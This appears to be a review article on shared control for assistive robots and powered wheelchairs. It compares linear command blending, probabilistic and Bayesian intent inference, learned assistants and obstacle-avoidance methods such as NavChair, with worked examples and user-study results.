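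The average of two safe headings is always safe if the safe headings form one unbroken range, as they do at a single doorway. Mathematicians call such a set convex. A pillar in the path splits the safe headings into two ranges, which makes the set non-convex, and the average of one heading from each range can point at the pillar.

Blending can also fail when both commands come from automatic controllers. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) discusses blending a controller built for performance with one built for safety. Their commands can cancel each other, or the machine can settle in a state that is neither controller's target.

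Guler and colleagues saw signs of the same problem with people. Ten participants used hand-held controllers in virtual reality to steer a simulated robot arm, picking up three cubes among obstacles and putting them in a basket. Blending in commands from a grasp planner tended to increase collisions, unless a safety filter checked the blended command afterwards. Collisions were lowest when the filter checked the operator's own commands without any blending. The researchers call these results trends because the group was small. A filter placed after the blend also receives only the averaged command. If that command points at the pillar, the filter can stop or deflect the chair, but it has no information that the person and the automation had each found a way round.

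### Blending as a special case

Trautman argued that the average discards this information because it starts from one command per party. He proposed a method he called probabilistic shared control, which starts from a joint probability model. The model scores every combination of a path for the person, a path for the machine and paths for anyone moving nearby. A combination scores well if the person's path fits their joystick input so far, the machine's path is safe and efficient, and the two paths are close together. The machine then follows its own path from the highest-scoring combination.

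Linear blending comes out of this model under certain conditions. Take the person's heading h as exactly what they want. Let the machine's good headings form a bell curve around its favourite, m, with a variance (the square of the spread) of σR. Let the score for agreement also fall off as a bell curve, with variance γ, so that a small γ ties the machine closely to the person. The total score of a heading f is then

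exp(−(f − h)²/2γ) × exp(−(f − m)²/2σR)

and the heading with the highest score is

f = σR/(σR + γ) × h + γ/(σR + γ) × m

This is linear blending with α = γ/(σR + γ), where α is the machine's weight. Suppose γ is 25, a spread of 5 degrees. In an open hall where many headings are almost equally good, σR might be 100, a spread of 10 degrees, and the person's weight is then 100/125, or 0.8. In a narrow doorway with a spread of 2.5 degrees, σR is 6.25 and the person's weight falls to 0.2. Designers had already been setting the weights by hand to favor the machine where there is less room for error, and the formula gives a reason for doing so.

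The derivation needs three assumptions: the person has one intention and the joystick expresses it exactly, the machine's good headings have a single peak, and the score for agreement has this bell shape. The second assumption is false at the pillar. Suppose the machine gives the right-hand route a weight of 0.55 and the left-hand route 0.45, each with a variance of 25. Linear blending keeps only the route with the higher weight. Since σR and γ are equal, it averages the person's 20 degrees left with the machine's 20 degrees right, and the chair hits the pillar. The full model keeps both routes and compares each with the person's heading. The right-hand route is 40 degrees away from that heading, which multiplies its score by exp(−16), about one ten-millionth. The left-hand route scores about seven million times higher, so the chair goes left, as the person wanted.

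Trautman proved more generally that linear blending is "suboptimal" for agreement, safety and efficiency together if either party has more than one plausible course. The theorem measures all three by the joint model's own score, so maximizing that score is expected to do best. How good the result is for the wheelchair user depends on whether the model is right, and in particular on whether the planner has detected the gap on the left.

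The bell curves can cause trouble too. With the numbers above, a user who steers straight at the pillar pulls each route halfway towards their own heading, to 10 degrees, which is the pillar's edge. To avoid this, Trautman says the curves for safe routes have to be narrow and the model should allow for joystick input that doesn't exactly match what the user means.

Trautman also criticized systems that, like Dragan and Srinivasa's, use the person's input to predict a goal, plan towards that goal and then average the plan with the person's input. This counts the same joystick movement twice. A designer could reduce the weight given to the person's input, but he saw no principled way to work out by how much.

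Adding a guard that ignores unsafe human commands to linear blending can make the robot override an operator who knows something it doesn't. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) gives an example. A robot's operator sees a crowd waiting for a lift, hears it coming and steers towards the people, knowing that they are about to clear the way. The guard detects only a blocked path, overrides the operator and sends the robot along the wall, where the crowd then catches it. The probabilistic model still considers an unlikely route through the crowd, so it can follow the operator's command. However, this was a thought experiment, and the 2015 paper reported no experiments either. A model that follows the operator in this case would also have to recognize when an operator was not looking.

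Keeping many routes takes a lot of computation. Three possible intentions for the person and four for the robot make twelve combinations. *Breaking the Human-Robot Deadlock* (Trautman, 2017) gives almost no weight to combinations in which the person and robot block each other, and the number of combinations left equals the smaller of the two numbers of intentions, which is three here.

### The wheelchair test

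Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues built a practical version for wheelchairs, which have to choose a speed and a rate of turn several times a second. Their planner listed the pairs that the chair could reach in the next moment without a collision, and scored each for direction, clearance and speed. The program multiplied this score by a second score for how well the pair matched the user's intention, and the chair carried out the pair with the highest product. The final command always comes from the planner's list, so it is never an average that hasn't been checked for collisions.

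The model of the user depended on the device. The program took joystick input literally. A head array with three switches and a sip-and-puff switch, which the user sucks and blows on, can each indicate only eight directions. When someone signalled a turn with either of these, the program treated the direction as the centre of a bell curve. The curve was wider for sip-and-puff because that device is harder to use.

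The researchers compared this method with linear blending based on the distance rule above, and with no assistance. Participants sat in a stationary wheelchair and drove a simulated one through a corridor with several tight places, across an open space and through a narrow doorway. Thirteen able-bodied people aged 23 to 30 took part, but three could not finish the course with the sip-and-puff switch, so the results cover ten. Each drove once for about five minutes with every combination of device and assistance. The table gives the mean number of collisions and the spread between participants.

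| Assistance | Sip-and-puff | Head array |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 ± 22.5 | 8.6 ± 8.1 |
| Linear blending | 9.4 ± 14.1 | 1.3 ± 0.7 |
| Probabilistic | 5.4 ± 3.5 | 2.2 ± 1.3 |

Linear blending and the probabilistic method both clearly reduced collisions with sip-and-puff and the head array. Neither made a significant difference with the joystick, probably because these participants could already steer well with it. The probabilistic method averaged fewer collisions than blending with sip-and-puff but more with the head array, and Ezeh and colleagues judged the two methods' performance similar overall. The large spread in the sip-and-puff results for blending suggests that a few participants had many more collisions than the others, and the difference of four between the means is small compared with that spread.

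Participants using the head array also preferred blending, which shortened their route from 71.9 to 65.3 metres. They may have found blending easier to learn because it restricted their movements less. With sip-and-puff, participants rated the probabilistic method significantly more useful than no assistance, and rated blending between the two. Neither method changed the workload they reported.

These results hardly test Trautman's theorem, so they do not refute it. The theorem concerns places with two good routes, and a corridor or a doorway mostly has one. The experiment's version of blending also gave the planner nearly all the control near obstacles, where a collision is most likely, and so kept α out of the dangerous middle range there. A better test would put pillars in the corridor and record which side the person and the planner each chose.

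The experiment shows how much the safety of the probabilistic method depends on the planner. Every candidate command was supposed to be free of collisions, so in theory the chair should never have hit anything. But the cells in the planner's map were about as large as the clearance in the tight places, so some commands that looked safe were not. *Probabilistic vs linear blending approaches to shared control for wheelchair driving* (2017), an earlier paper from the same research, reported that the probabilistic method was safer than blending, particularly for novices. The later experiment used an improved version and found no such general advantage.

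### Blending goals, and proving a blend safe

Another way to avoid the pillar is to blend at the level of goals. The person's input changes the machine's estimate of how likely each goal is, and the machine then plans a whole route. If the user steers left, the left gap becomes the more likely goal and the chair drives through it. Guler and colleagues note that this has made assisted navigation more responsive in cluttered spaces. The machine still has to choose between the goals, because averaging the positions of two gaps gives the position of the pillar between them. Its list of goals must also include the one the person wants.

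Other researchers try to prove in advance that a blend is safe. *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees* (2016) models the task as a Markov decision process, a set of states in which each action leads to other states with known probabilities. The person and the machine each have a strategy, which gives the probability of choosing each action in a given state. A blending function sets how much weight each strategy gets in each state.

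This form of blending averages the probabilities of each action instead of averaging headings. If the person always goes left at the pillar, the machine always goes right and their weights are equal, the blended strategy goes left half the time and right half the time. It never goes straight ahead, because neither party chooses that. However, a chair that picked a new action at random every moment might weave in front of the pillar. Once both strategies are written down, a computer can calculate the probability of reaching an unsafe state and look for a machine strategy that keeps that probability below a limit.

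The guarantee holds only if the person behaves as the model predicts. Suppose the model gives a user a 10 per cent chance of steering towards an obstacle in some state, and the machine never does so. With equal weights, the blended strategy does it 5 per cent of the time. If the user is tired and the true figure is 40 per cent, the blend does it 20 per cent of the time, and the proof does not cover that user. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* points out that even a weight that is provably safe in every state may bring in the cautious controller earlier than necessary.

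### Blending with a pretrained robot

The machine command can now come from a general-purpose model trained on large collections of robot data. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used one called π0.5, which turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Such models often fail when an object is somewhere unexpected. The researchers let a person with a gamepad correct the arm while the model ran, and compared three ways to set α. α was 1 whenever the person wasn't using the gamepad.

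With takeover, any input from the person set α to 0. With equal blending, it set α to 0.5. The third rule depended on the angle θ between the two commands:

α = 1/(1 + e^(−6 cos θ))

The model gets a weight of 0.998 if it and the person move the arm in the same direction, and 0.002 if they move it in opposite directions. The gripper needed a separate rule under all three methods, because the average of open and closed is not useful for holding a cup.

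Fourteen able-bodied people tried the system in simulation, with tasks such as putting cups on plates. Thirteen of them also used a real arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. They watched through a camera and did not know which method was active. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts.

| Method | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Person alone | 44.0 | 34.5 |
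| Takeover | 65.5 | 77.4 |
| Equal blending | 44.0 | 64.3 |
| Agreement-based blending | 75.0 | 67.2 |

On the real arm, all three methods were significantly better than the person alone, and people were active for less than half the time. Takeover, which never averages commands, had the highest success rate there and the most first-place votes, so much of the benefit seems to come from letting the model work until someone needs to correct it. In simulation, only agreement-based blending was significantly better than the person alone. Equal blending brought no improvement, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that people reported a high workload with it because one task required them to keep pushing in the opposite direction to the model. This is the cancellation in Dragan and Srinivasa's proof, where two equally strong and opposite commands sum to zero at a weight of 0.5.

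The test conditions favoured shared control, because the model usually failed at the tasks and the camera view made manual control difficult. When one expert user did three other tasks in the same room as the arm, manual control succeeded every time, compared with 98 per cent for agreement-based blending and 93 per cent for equal blending. A man with quadriplegia and long experience of controlling robots also tested the system at home. On the real arm he was 15.5 per cent faster with assistance and equally successful, but he reported less workload without it and ranked manual control first.

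Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that both forms of blending can still drive the arm into an obstacle when the person and the model choose different sides. Their agreement formula sets the machine's weight according to the angle between the two commands. If the person steers 20 degrees left at the pillar and the machine steers 20 degrees right, the commands are 40 degrees apart, which counts as close agreement. The machine gets a weight of 0.99 and takes the chair round on the right, against the person's wishes. If the person steers 45 degrees left and the machine 45 degrees right, the commands are 90 degrees apart, the machine's weight is 0.5 and the chair drives straight into the pillar.

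## How does the machine infer what the person wants?

If the joystick indicated which side of the pillar the user wanted to pass, the wheelchair's computer could plan a route on that side instead of averaging two headings. But the joystick gives only a direction, and the same push can fit several goals. Intent inference means estimating the person's goal from their inputs and surroundings. Many systems do this with Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities with new evidence.

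Suppose there are two doors ahead of the wheelchair, and the computer starts by treating them as equally likely. The user pushes the joystick slightly left. According to the designer's model of the user, this input has a likelihood of 0.6 if the user wants the left door and 0.2 if they want the right one. The belief in the left door becomes

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

A second push of the same kind starts from 0.75 and raises the belief to

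(0.75 × 0.6) / (0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2) = 0.90

Each push is three times as likely if the person wants the left door, so it triples the odds of that door, from 1:1 to 3:1 to 9:1. This calculation treats each push as separate evidence. If a program read a joystick held steady fifty times a second and counted every reading this way, its estimated probability for the left door would be close to 100% within a fraction of a second.

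*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) derives the likelihoods from the assumption that people usually choose inputs that take them efficiently to their goal. The program calculates a cost for each input under each goal, and the likelihood of an input falls exponentially as its cost rises. An input with a cost one unit higher than another's is about 2.7 times less likely.

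Bayes' rule can only divide probability among the goals on the list. If the list contains only doors and the user is heading for the light switch beside the left door, the same two pushes still raise the left door's probability to 0.90.

### Helping before the goal is clear

The simplest way to use the belief is to wait until one goal is likely enough and then help towards it. Javdani and colleagues call this predict-then-act, and count Dragan and Srinivasa's blending and Carlson and Demiris's smart wheelchair as examples. Their alternative is to choose the action that is best on average over all the goals. Suppose the journey to each door would take this long, depending on the chair's next move:

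| Next move | Seconds to left door | Seconds to right door |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 10 | 15 |
| Go straight | 11 | 11 |
| Turn right | 15 | 10 |

Before the first push, going straight has an expected time of 11 seconds and either turn has 12.5. After one push, going straight is still slightly better, at 11 seconds compared with 11.25 for turning left. After two pushes, turning left is best at 10.5 seconds. A predict-then-act system with a threshold of 0.9 would give no help until the second push, although going straight was useful from the start.

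Formally, this is a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which part of the state, here the user's goal, is hidden. An exact solution would have to account for how each possible action might change the user's later inputs, and so the machine's later beliefs about the goal. That is too much to compute for an arm that can move continuously in any direction.

Javdani and colleagues therefore use an approximation called hindsight optimization, which assumes that the goal will become known at the next step. The program can then work out the cost of an action for each goal separately, as in the table, and average the costs, weighting each by the belief that the user has that goal. This is fast enough to run fifty times a second. However, the robot never moves just to find out what the user wants, because the calculation assumes it is about to learn that anyway. Javdani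 and colleagues consider this acceptable, since users keep supplying inputs and tend to dislike being treated as a source of answers.

Averaging costs can avoid the pillar, because driving into it has a high cost whichever side the user prefers. But this works only if the cost includes collisions, and in Javdani and colleagues' experiments it depended only on the distance to the targets. Their program also moved the arm towards all the goals in proportion to their probability, without comparing whole routes. If an obstacle stood between two equally likely goals, the arm could hit it, as can happen when two headings are averaged.

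### Faster, but not always preferred

Javdani and colleagues first compared hindsight optimization with predict-then-act blending in a grasping task. Ten people with experience in robotics used joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster with hindsight optimization and moved the joysticks less, but felt less in control. Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimization), which was not statistically significant with so few people. One participant got faster with practice but wrote, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own".

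The second task was harder. Twenty-three able-bodied people used a commercial assistive arm to position a fork above one of three bites of food. The joystick controlled only two directions of movement at a time, so they had to keep switching modes. The blending system had no confident prediction 69 per cent of the time, and took 29 seconds on average to reach one. By then the participants had usually done the hardest part, turning the fork to point down. Hindsight optimization could help turn the fork from the start, because the fork had to point down whichever bite the person wanted.

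People succeeded more often and finished faster with hindsight optimization than with blending or manual control. Blending was not significantly better than manual control on either measure. This time participants also ranked hindsight optimization above blending. Full autonomy was fastest, but the system chose which bite to take, and one person complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". On average, participants ranked manual control above full autonomy, though the difference was not significant.

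The two results fit Dragan and Srinivasa's suspicion that people welcome strong help when a task is difficult and resent it when they could manage alone. Speed is a poor guide to preference in newer systems too. *Intent at a Glance* (2026) tested an arm that infers the task from where the user looks. Its healthy participants performed better and more efficiently with the arm than with a gaze-controlled panel, but they did not prefer it.

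### Learning to help without a list of goals

Nobody can list in advance every goal a person might have in a kitchen or on a street. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an assistant that needs neither a list of goals nor a model of the user. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from a numerical reward which ones lead to good results. The assistant received the sensor readings and the user's command together, and learned to estimate the value of each possible action. It had to learn any link between the user's commands and their goal from this training.

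The assistant discards actions whose values are too far below the highest and carries out whichever remaining action is closest to the user's command. A tolerance between 0 and 1 sets the cut-off. If the values run from 0 to 10 and the tolerance is 0.6, the assistant keeps every action with a value of at least 4.

The main test was Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The assistant could not see the flags. Its reward penalized speed and tilt throughout, with a large bonus for landing in the right place and a large penalty for crashing. Twelve people played 30 games with help and 30 without, and all of them landed successfully more often and crashed less with help. With help, they also landed successfully more often than the assistant did alone, but they crashed more often.

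Reddy and colleagues then had four people land a real drone with its camera pointing at a chosen object. These pilots also did better with help. In this test, however, the tolerance was 1 whenever the pilot pressed a key and 0 otherwise, so the pilot's commands passed through unchanged. The assistant flew only when the pilot did nothing, which is closer to taking turns than to sharing control.

An assistant trained on one kind of user can be useless to another. One simulated pilot only signalled the direction of the landing site and left the rest to the assistant. This pilot succeeded in 46 per cent of games with an assistant trained on its own behaviour, and in none with an assistant trained on a pilot with slow reactions. When the possible goals and the pilot's behaviour were roughly known, explicit Bayesian inference worked better than training the network to infer the goal.

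*Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (2022) reports a larger study of a learned assistant, in which 28 people tried to land a drone on one of nine platforms when depth was hard to judge. The assistant used two depth cameras and was not told which platform the pilot had chosen. With its help, the share of successful landings rose from 51.4 to 98.2 per cent.

Reinforcement learning needs a real or simulated user to train with and a reward, which is difficult to write well. *To the Noise and Back* (Yoneda, Sun and colleagues, 2023) needed only recordings of good behaviour, with the goals removed. It used them to train a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove random noise from examples. Given pure noise, the model produces a new action that resembles the recordings. The method instead gives it the user's action with some noise added. With a little noise, the result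 stays close to the user's action and keeps most of the user's mistakes. Adding more noise makes the result more expert but removes more of the user's intention. In a simple test with two goals, a simulated pilot always wanted the left one, but only about half the runs went there when the maximum amount of noise was added.

With this assistant, seventeen people playing Lunar Lander raised their success rate from 2 to 32 per cent, and their crash rate fell from 98 to 61 per cent. When users placed a disk on one of two posts with a real robot arm, assistance raised success from 89 to 100 per cent. But it made an expert simulated pilot worse at pushing a block to the correct place, lowering its success rate from 99 to 95 per cent.

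The method still partly depends on a reward, because the recordings for the simulated tasks came from programs trained by reinforcement learning. It doesn't need a list of goals, but Yoneda and colleagues make a less obvious limiting assumption, that whatever the user wants appears somewhere in the recordings. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) also trains a diffusion model on expert recordings without goals, but adds a rule that chooses between the person's action and the model's at each moment.

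### Using models that already know about objects

Some recent systems start from models trained on very large collections of images, text or robot data. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o, a general model that can interpret images, to infer what a person wants a two-armed mobile robot to do. If someone moves a jar of pasta towards a laptop and a cooking pot, the pot is the more plausible target, even if the laptop is closer.

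The model first lists tasks that make sense in the scene, then chooses one based on the robot's recent camera images and movements. The program queries the model several times in parallel and offers help only if enough of the answers match. The user confirms or rejects the suggestion with a key. If the user confirms, the robot does that step alone, so the user and the robot trade control. The model needed no training for these tasks, but the researchers had to supply a library of skills such as pouring and opening doors.

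Thirteen able-bodied people used the system for three household and office tasks. They succeeded in 88.9 per cent of attempts, compared with 76.4 per cent under manual control and 45.0 per cent with a Bayesian method. The comparison doesn't count against Bayes' rule itself, because the Bayesian method judged goals by the gripper's distance from each object and had no information that pasta belongs in a pot. Liu and colleagues also found that the agreement check reduced wrong predictions. Waiting for a longer history of movements made the predictions more accurate but made more work for the user.

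*Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies Bayes' rule to whole movements, so it needs no list of goals. It uses π0.5, the pretrained robot model that Zhou and colleagues blended with gamepad commands. The user says what they want, and the model proposes likely movements. The program treats these as the starting belief and the joystick input as an imprecise measurement of the movement the user intends. It adjusts the movement while the model is still generating it, instead of averaging two finished commands. In a test with a grape and a drawer, this gave shorter paths than linear blending.

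A pretrained model moves the arm until it is about to grasp or release something. Such models often fail at this point, so the system prompts the user for help. A small detector, developed with over 12,000 images from the wrist camera, recognizes these moments. The pretrained model needed no further training.

Seventeen novices used the system to tidy a table, which involved five smaller tasks. They completed 91.3 per cent of these, compared with 96.3 per cent using the joystick alone and 13.7 per cent when the model acted on spoken commands alone. They were slightly slower than with the joystick alone and trusted the system less, but they had to give input for only 56.5 per cent of the time and reported much less effort. So far, the system has reduced users' work without improving their results, and all the participants were able-bodied.

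Differences between users remain a problem for learned systems. *Adaptor* (2026) addresses this by randomly varying and shortening the recorded movements during training, so that its model learns to recognize an intention from incomplete or unusual movements. On all six tasks, it had the highest success rate and the shortest teleoperation time of the methods compared, although that time excludes periods when the robot worked alone.

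### Learning from blended corrections

Song and colleagues left the pretrained model unchanged, but *BlenDAgger* trains the robot on corrections that blend the person's commands with the robot's. In the usual method, the person takes over completely to make a correction. *BlenDAgger* has no list of goals, and it gives the person's command more weight when they push hard, when their command differs from the robot's, or when the situation is unlike the robot's training data.

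The researchers started with 45 demonstrations of each task and added five rounds of corrections, with 15 attempts in each. Working alone, the robot then put a can in a cupboard in 70 per cent of tests after blended corrections and 40 per cent after takeovers. For scooping almonds into a bag, the success rates were 50 and 15 per cent. Each rate comes from only 20 tests, and two of the researchers gave the corrections. Blending sped up corrections by 14 novices but did not clearly change the workload they reported. The novices' corrections also improved the robot less than the researchers' did.

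Blended corrections may have the advantage because they stay closer to movements the robot has already learned. The exact formula may matter less, since even an equal blend led to 15 per cent success after three rounds of a simulated coffee-making task, compared with 5 per cent for takeovers and 27 per cent for the full formula. But with an equal blend, the robot typically took 1.15 seconds to follow the person's correction closely, compared with 0.20 seconds with the full formula and 0.15 with a takeover. A one-second delay would be unsafe in a moving wheelchair, though it may be harmless with a coffee cup.

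### When the inference is wrong

If its confidence estimates are accurate, a robot that acts when it is 90 per cent confident will be wrong about a tenth of the time, which is within Dragan and Srinivasa's 16 per cent limit for aggressive help. One that acts at 75 per cent will be wrong about a quarter of the time, which exceeds the limit. But the limit is a weak standard for safety because it concerns only the average time saved, and one wrong guess might waste a few seconds while another spills a hot drink on someone. The method of Oh and colleagues leaves the user more authority when the robot's belief is spread over several goals. This protects the user when the robot is uncertain, but not when it is confident and wrong.

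A system can also reinforce its own wrong guess. Suppose the computer infers the goal from the wheelchair's path and has already begun steering towards the left door. It then treats the chair's leftward movement as more evidence for the left door and steers left more firmly. Javdani and colleagues avoided this loop by updating the system's estimate of the goal only from the user's inputs.

Their robot could still be wrong about where a goal was. In the feeding study, the camera sometimes slightly misjudged where a bite was, and when users tried to correct the fork's position, the robot kept pulling it back to the wrong place. Some users succeeded anyway, but the program had no way to recognize that they were right. Song and colleagues found a similar weakness in pretrained models. After opening a drawer, the arm stayed beside it when the user asked for a grape from the table, and the user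 had to pull the arm away. They warn that small joystick corrections cannot reliably fix a serious misunderstanding of the task.

People also change how they steer when a machine helps them. In the grasping study, some users let the robot do most of the moving and pushed only to indicate which object they wanted. Others pushed against movements they disliked. The inference model assumed that users steered as they would without help, so a push meant only to cancel an unwanted movement could count as evidence for a goal in the direction of the push.

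Some researchers try to model this adaptation. Javdani and colleagues describe work by Nikolaidis and colleagues in which the robot estimates how willing a user is to change their plan, and steers willing users towards a goal it rates more highly. This may help a user who has overlooked a better way to carry a table. But if the user has simply chosen a different marshmallow, the robot is steering them away from the one they want.

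### Showing the user the inferred goal

A user can correct a wrong inference sooner if they know what the robot has inferred. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 25 people, who used a joystick and a robot arm to put groceries on shelves and to sort recycling from a cluttered table. Each person did both tasks under six conditions. Two conditions gave no feedback. In one, the person controlled the arm manually, and in the other, the robot assisted by blending in more of its own command as its confidence rose. The other four conditions added feedback to this assistance, either on a screen or by voice. The screen showed either a box around the most likely object or boxes around all the candidates with confidence scores. The voice named either the most likely object or the leading candidates with their scores.

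All four kinds of feedback increased the share of time in which the robot's inferred goal matched the user's and reduced how often the inferred goal changed. The four did not differ significantly on either measure, so naming the most likely goal was enough. The inference program was the same throughout, so the improvement came from the users. When they could see or hear that the inferred goal was wrong, they apparently steered in a way that made their goal clearer.

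Compared with assistance without feedback, only the single box in the recycling task significantly increased trust, from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7. Preferences also depended on the task. For the shelves, 52 per cent preferred the screen with all the scores. On the cluttered recycling table, 48 per cent preferred the single box and only 16 per cent wanted all the scores. Few people chose the voice that read out scores, and one said it was too distracting.

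Belsare and colleagues conclude that designers should make the inferred goal clear before adding more detail. Showing every candidate can reveal when the right object is missing from the system's list. A wheelchair user heading for the light switch would see boxes around both doors and none around the switch, and would know that steering more clearly would not help. The study's tasks did not test this advantage, because the list always included the right object.

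## How do smart wheelchairs correct the joystick, and do they prevent collisions?

A wheelchair's computer can be useful without knowing where the user is going. For example, a system that only keeps the chair away from the door frame can still help someone reach the light switch beside the door. Other systems guess the user's destination so they can help line the chair up with a doorway.

*SWADAPT1* (Leblong, Fraudet and colleagues, 2021) identifies collisions as the main accident problem for people in powered wheelchairs. It cites a survey in which 54.7 per cent of 95 people had had at least one wheelchair accident in the previous three years. It also cites estimates that only a tenth of wheelchair users have an electric model, but that these chairs account for a quarter of accidents. A heavy chair can also run into and hurt someone other than its user.

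### NavChair and the parabola

Engineers at the University of Michigan built NavChair in the 1990s from a commercial powered wheelchair, a 33-megahertz computer and 12 ultrasonic sensors mounted on a lap tray. Simpson, Levine and colleagues (1998) describe in *NavChair* how the computer corrects the joystick. It divides the floor around the chair into small squares and counts how often the sensors have detected something in each one. Single readings are often wrong, but a square with a high count probably contains an object. The computer turns this map into a polar histogram, a graph of how dense the obstacles are in each direction. Density is higher when an object is close or when the sensors have detected it many times.

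Next, the computer adds a penalty for departing from the joystick's direction. The penalty is a parabola, a U-shaped curve that is lowest at that direction. The chair travels in the direction where the sum of density and penalty is lowest.

Suppose the user points the joystick at the edge of a cupboard, but the way is clearer to the right. The table uses made-up densities and three parabolic penalties, equal to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 times the square of the angle.

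| Degrees right of joystick | Obstacle density | Sum with wide parabola | Sum with medium parabola | Sum with narrow parabola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 80 |
| 20 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 210 |
| 30 | 5 | 50 | 95 | 455 |

The width of the parabola determines how much control the machine has over direction. With the wide parabola, the chair turns 20 degrees to avoid the cupboard. With the medium one it turns 10 degrees, and with the narrow one it keeps going where the user pointed.

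The narrow parabola sends the chair towards the cupboard, so the method needs a separate brake. *NavChair*, an earlier paper by Levine, Bell and Koren with the same main title, describes a routine that slows the chair as it approaches an obstacle and stops it a set distance away. They had first tried a method from autonomous robots, which always took the safe direction closest to the joystick's. It moved the chair quickly through clutter, but its turns felt sudden and unpredictable to the user. It also had no setting to give the user more or less control.

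NavChair picks one direction instead of averaging two, so it avoids the pillar problem when the user has clearly chosen a side. If the user points straight at the pillar, the two sides may have nearly equal sums, and a small error in the sonar map could determine which side NavChair picks.

The best width for the parabola depends on what the user is doing. A wide parabola works well in a crowded room, but at a doorway it can make the chair avoid the door posts by turning away from the door. NavChair therefore had a door mode with a narrow parabola, which kept the chair close to the user's direction while steering it away from the posts on each side and towards the middle. The computer still had to work out when to use this mode, since people pass many doors without wanting to go through them. Levine and colleagues tried adding a small disturbance to the joystick signal and measuring how the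 user reacted. In preliminary tests with two people, one reaction was enough to distinguish driving in an open room from driving in a hallway with 80 to 94 per cent accuracy.

Simpson and colleagues report a test in which an able-bodied driver steered through a slalom ten times with assistance and ten times without. Assistance increased the average time from 7.09 to 9.35 seconds and the average smallest distance to an obstacle from 526 to 592 millimetres. In another test, the opening was 32 inches wide, which was the minimum for wheelchair access in US federal buildings, and door mode got the chair through 70 per cent of the time. Without assistance, the able-bodied driver could get through a gap of 25 inches, the width of the chair itself. Most failures occurred because the chair approached the door at an angle, and the driver then had to back up and try again.

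A skilled driver has little to gain from NavChair, so these tests mainly measure the drawbacks of its assistance. Levine and colleagues came closer to testing its intended use by blindfolding a driver in a U-shaped hallway about 30 metres long, with two right-angle turns and a stretch of glass wall. The driver pointed the joystick roughly along the hallway and tried another direction whenever the chair stopped. With the parabola method, the chair hit nothing and averaged nearly 0.8 metres per second, about half the speed of an experienced driver who could see.

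### Lining up with a doorway

Carlson and Demiris, in *Collaborative Control for a Robotic Wheelchair*, tackled the angled approach by planning a path that straightens the chair before it reaches the door. Their chair had a map of the building with three doorways marked on it, and it worked out its own position from paper markers on the ceiling. To decide which doorway the user wanted, the computer calculated a confidence C for each:

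C = e^(−d) × e^(−2a/π)

Here d is the distance to the doorway in metres, and a is the angle in radians between the chair's heading and the direction of the doorway. The computer considers only the doorway with the highest confidence, and helps only if C is above 0.2. Carlson and Demiris chose this threshold by experiment, as the best compromise between missing doorways that users wanted and reacting to doorways they didn't want.

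If a door is 15 degrees off the chair's heading, C is about 0.31 at 1 metre, where help starts, and about 0.11 at 2 metres, where the user has full control. Distance matters much more than direction in this formula. Help starts at 1.6 metres if the chair is directly facing the door, but at 1 metre the user still gets help when the chair is facing 55 degrees away from it. Someone heading for the light switch could easily come within that range.

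The computer's confidence that the user is heading for a particular door depends on the chair's position and direction, not on the joystick. When the computer steers the chair towards a door, its confidence in that door therefore rises. Javdani and colleagues avoided this feedback loop by using only the user's inputs.

Once C passes the threshold, it becomes the machine's weight in a linear blend:

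final command = G × (C × machine command + (1 − C) × user's command)

At a confidence of 0.31, the computer supplies a little under a third of the blend. If the chair faces the door from 0.3 metres away, the confidence is 0.74 and the computer supplies about three quarters.

The factor G gives the user control over speed. It is the joystick deflection, as a fraction of the maximum, multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the joystick and the planned path, with a minimum of zero. If the user lets go, G is 0 and the chair stops. If they push the joystick fully at 15 degrees to the path, G is 0.97 and the chair hardly slows. At 60 degrees G is 0.5, and at 90 degrees the chair stops. The user can back away along the path until confidence drops below 0.2, and then has normal control again. The person who wants the light switch can refuse to go through the door, but may have to reverse before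 they can drive to the switch.

The blended command can steer the chair toward an obstacle even when the planned path is clear, so a second program checks the command against laser scanner readings. It calculates the area the chair will cover in the next tenth of a second and adds a margin that grows with speed. If anything is inside that area, the program tries directions alternately to the left and right, up to 45 degrees away, until it finds a clear one. The chair slows more for larger changes of direction.

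Twenty-one able-bodied volunteers drove the chair around an office and through three doorways, the narrowest of which left a total of 10 centimetres to spare. While driving, they also had to watch a screen and press a button to show which quarter of it had lit up. Carlson and Demiris added this task as a distraction because people in wheelchairs often do something else as they drive, such as looking for things on shop shelves.

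Without assistance, 76 per cent of the volunteers had at least one collision. With assistance, there was one collision in total, which happened because a broken bearing stopped a front wheel from steering. The average run took 32.6 seconds without assistance and 3.7 seconds longer with it. Three volunteers were faster with assistance, because without it they lost time reversing after head-on collisions.

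Assistance also made driving less demanding. At doorways, the volunteers' average reaction time in the game fell from 706 to 521 milliseconds. Their joystick movements became smoother, and their eyes moved around less. This frees the user to do other things, but a person who stops checking for obstacles is less likely to notice one that the sensors miss.

A woman who used a powered wheelchair for shopping and longer trips did the same test. She had complex regional pain syndrome and arthritis but could use a joystick well. Without assistance, she clipped one door frame by turning too early and hit another by approaching too fast. The assistance prevented similar crashes. She liked being able to get close enough to the water cooler to get herself a drink, but felt the chair sometimes corrected too much. She also found it could not detect overhanging tabletops, because its laser scanned at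 only one height.

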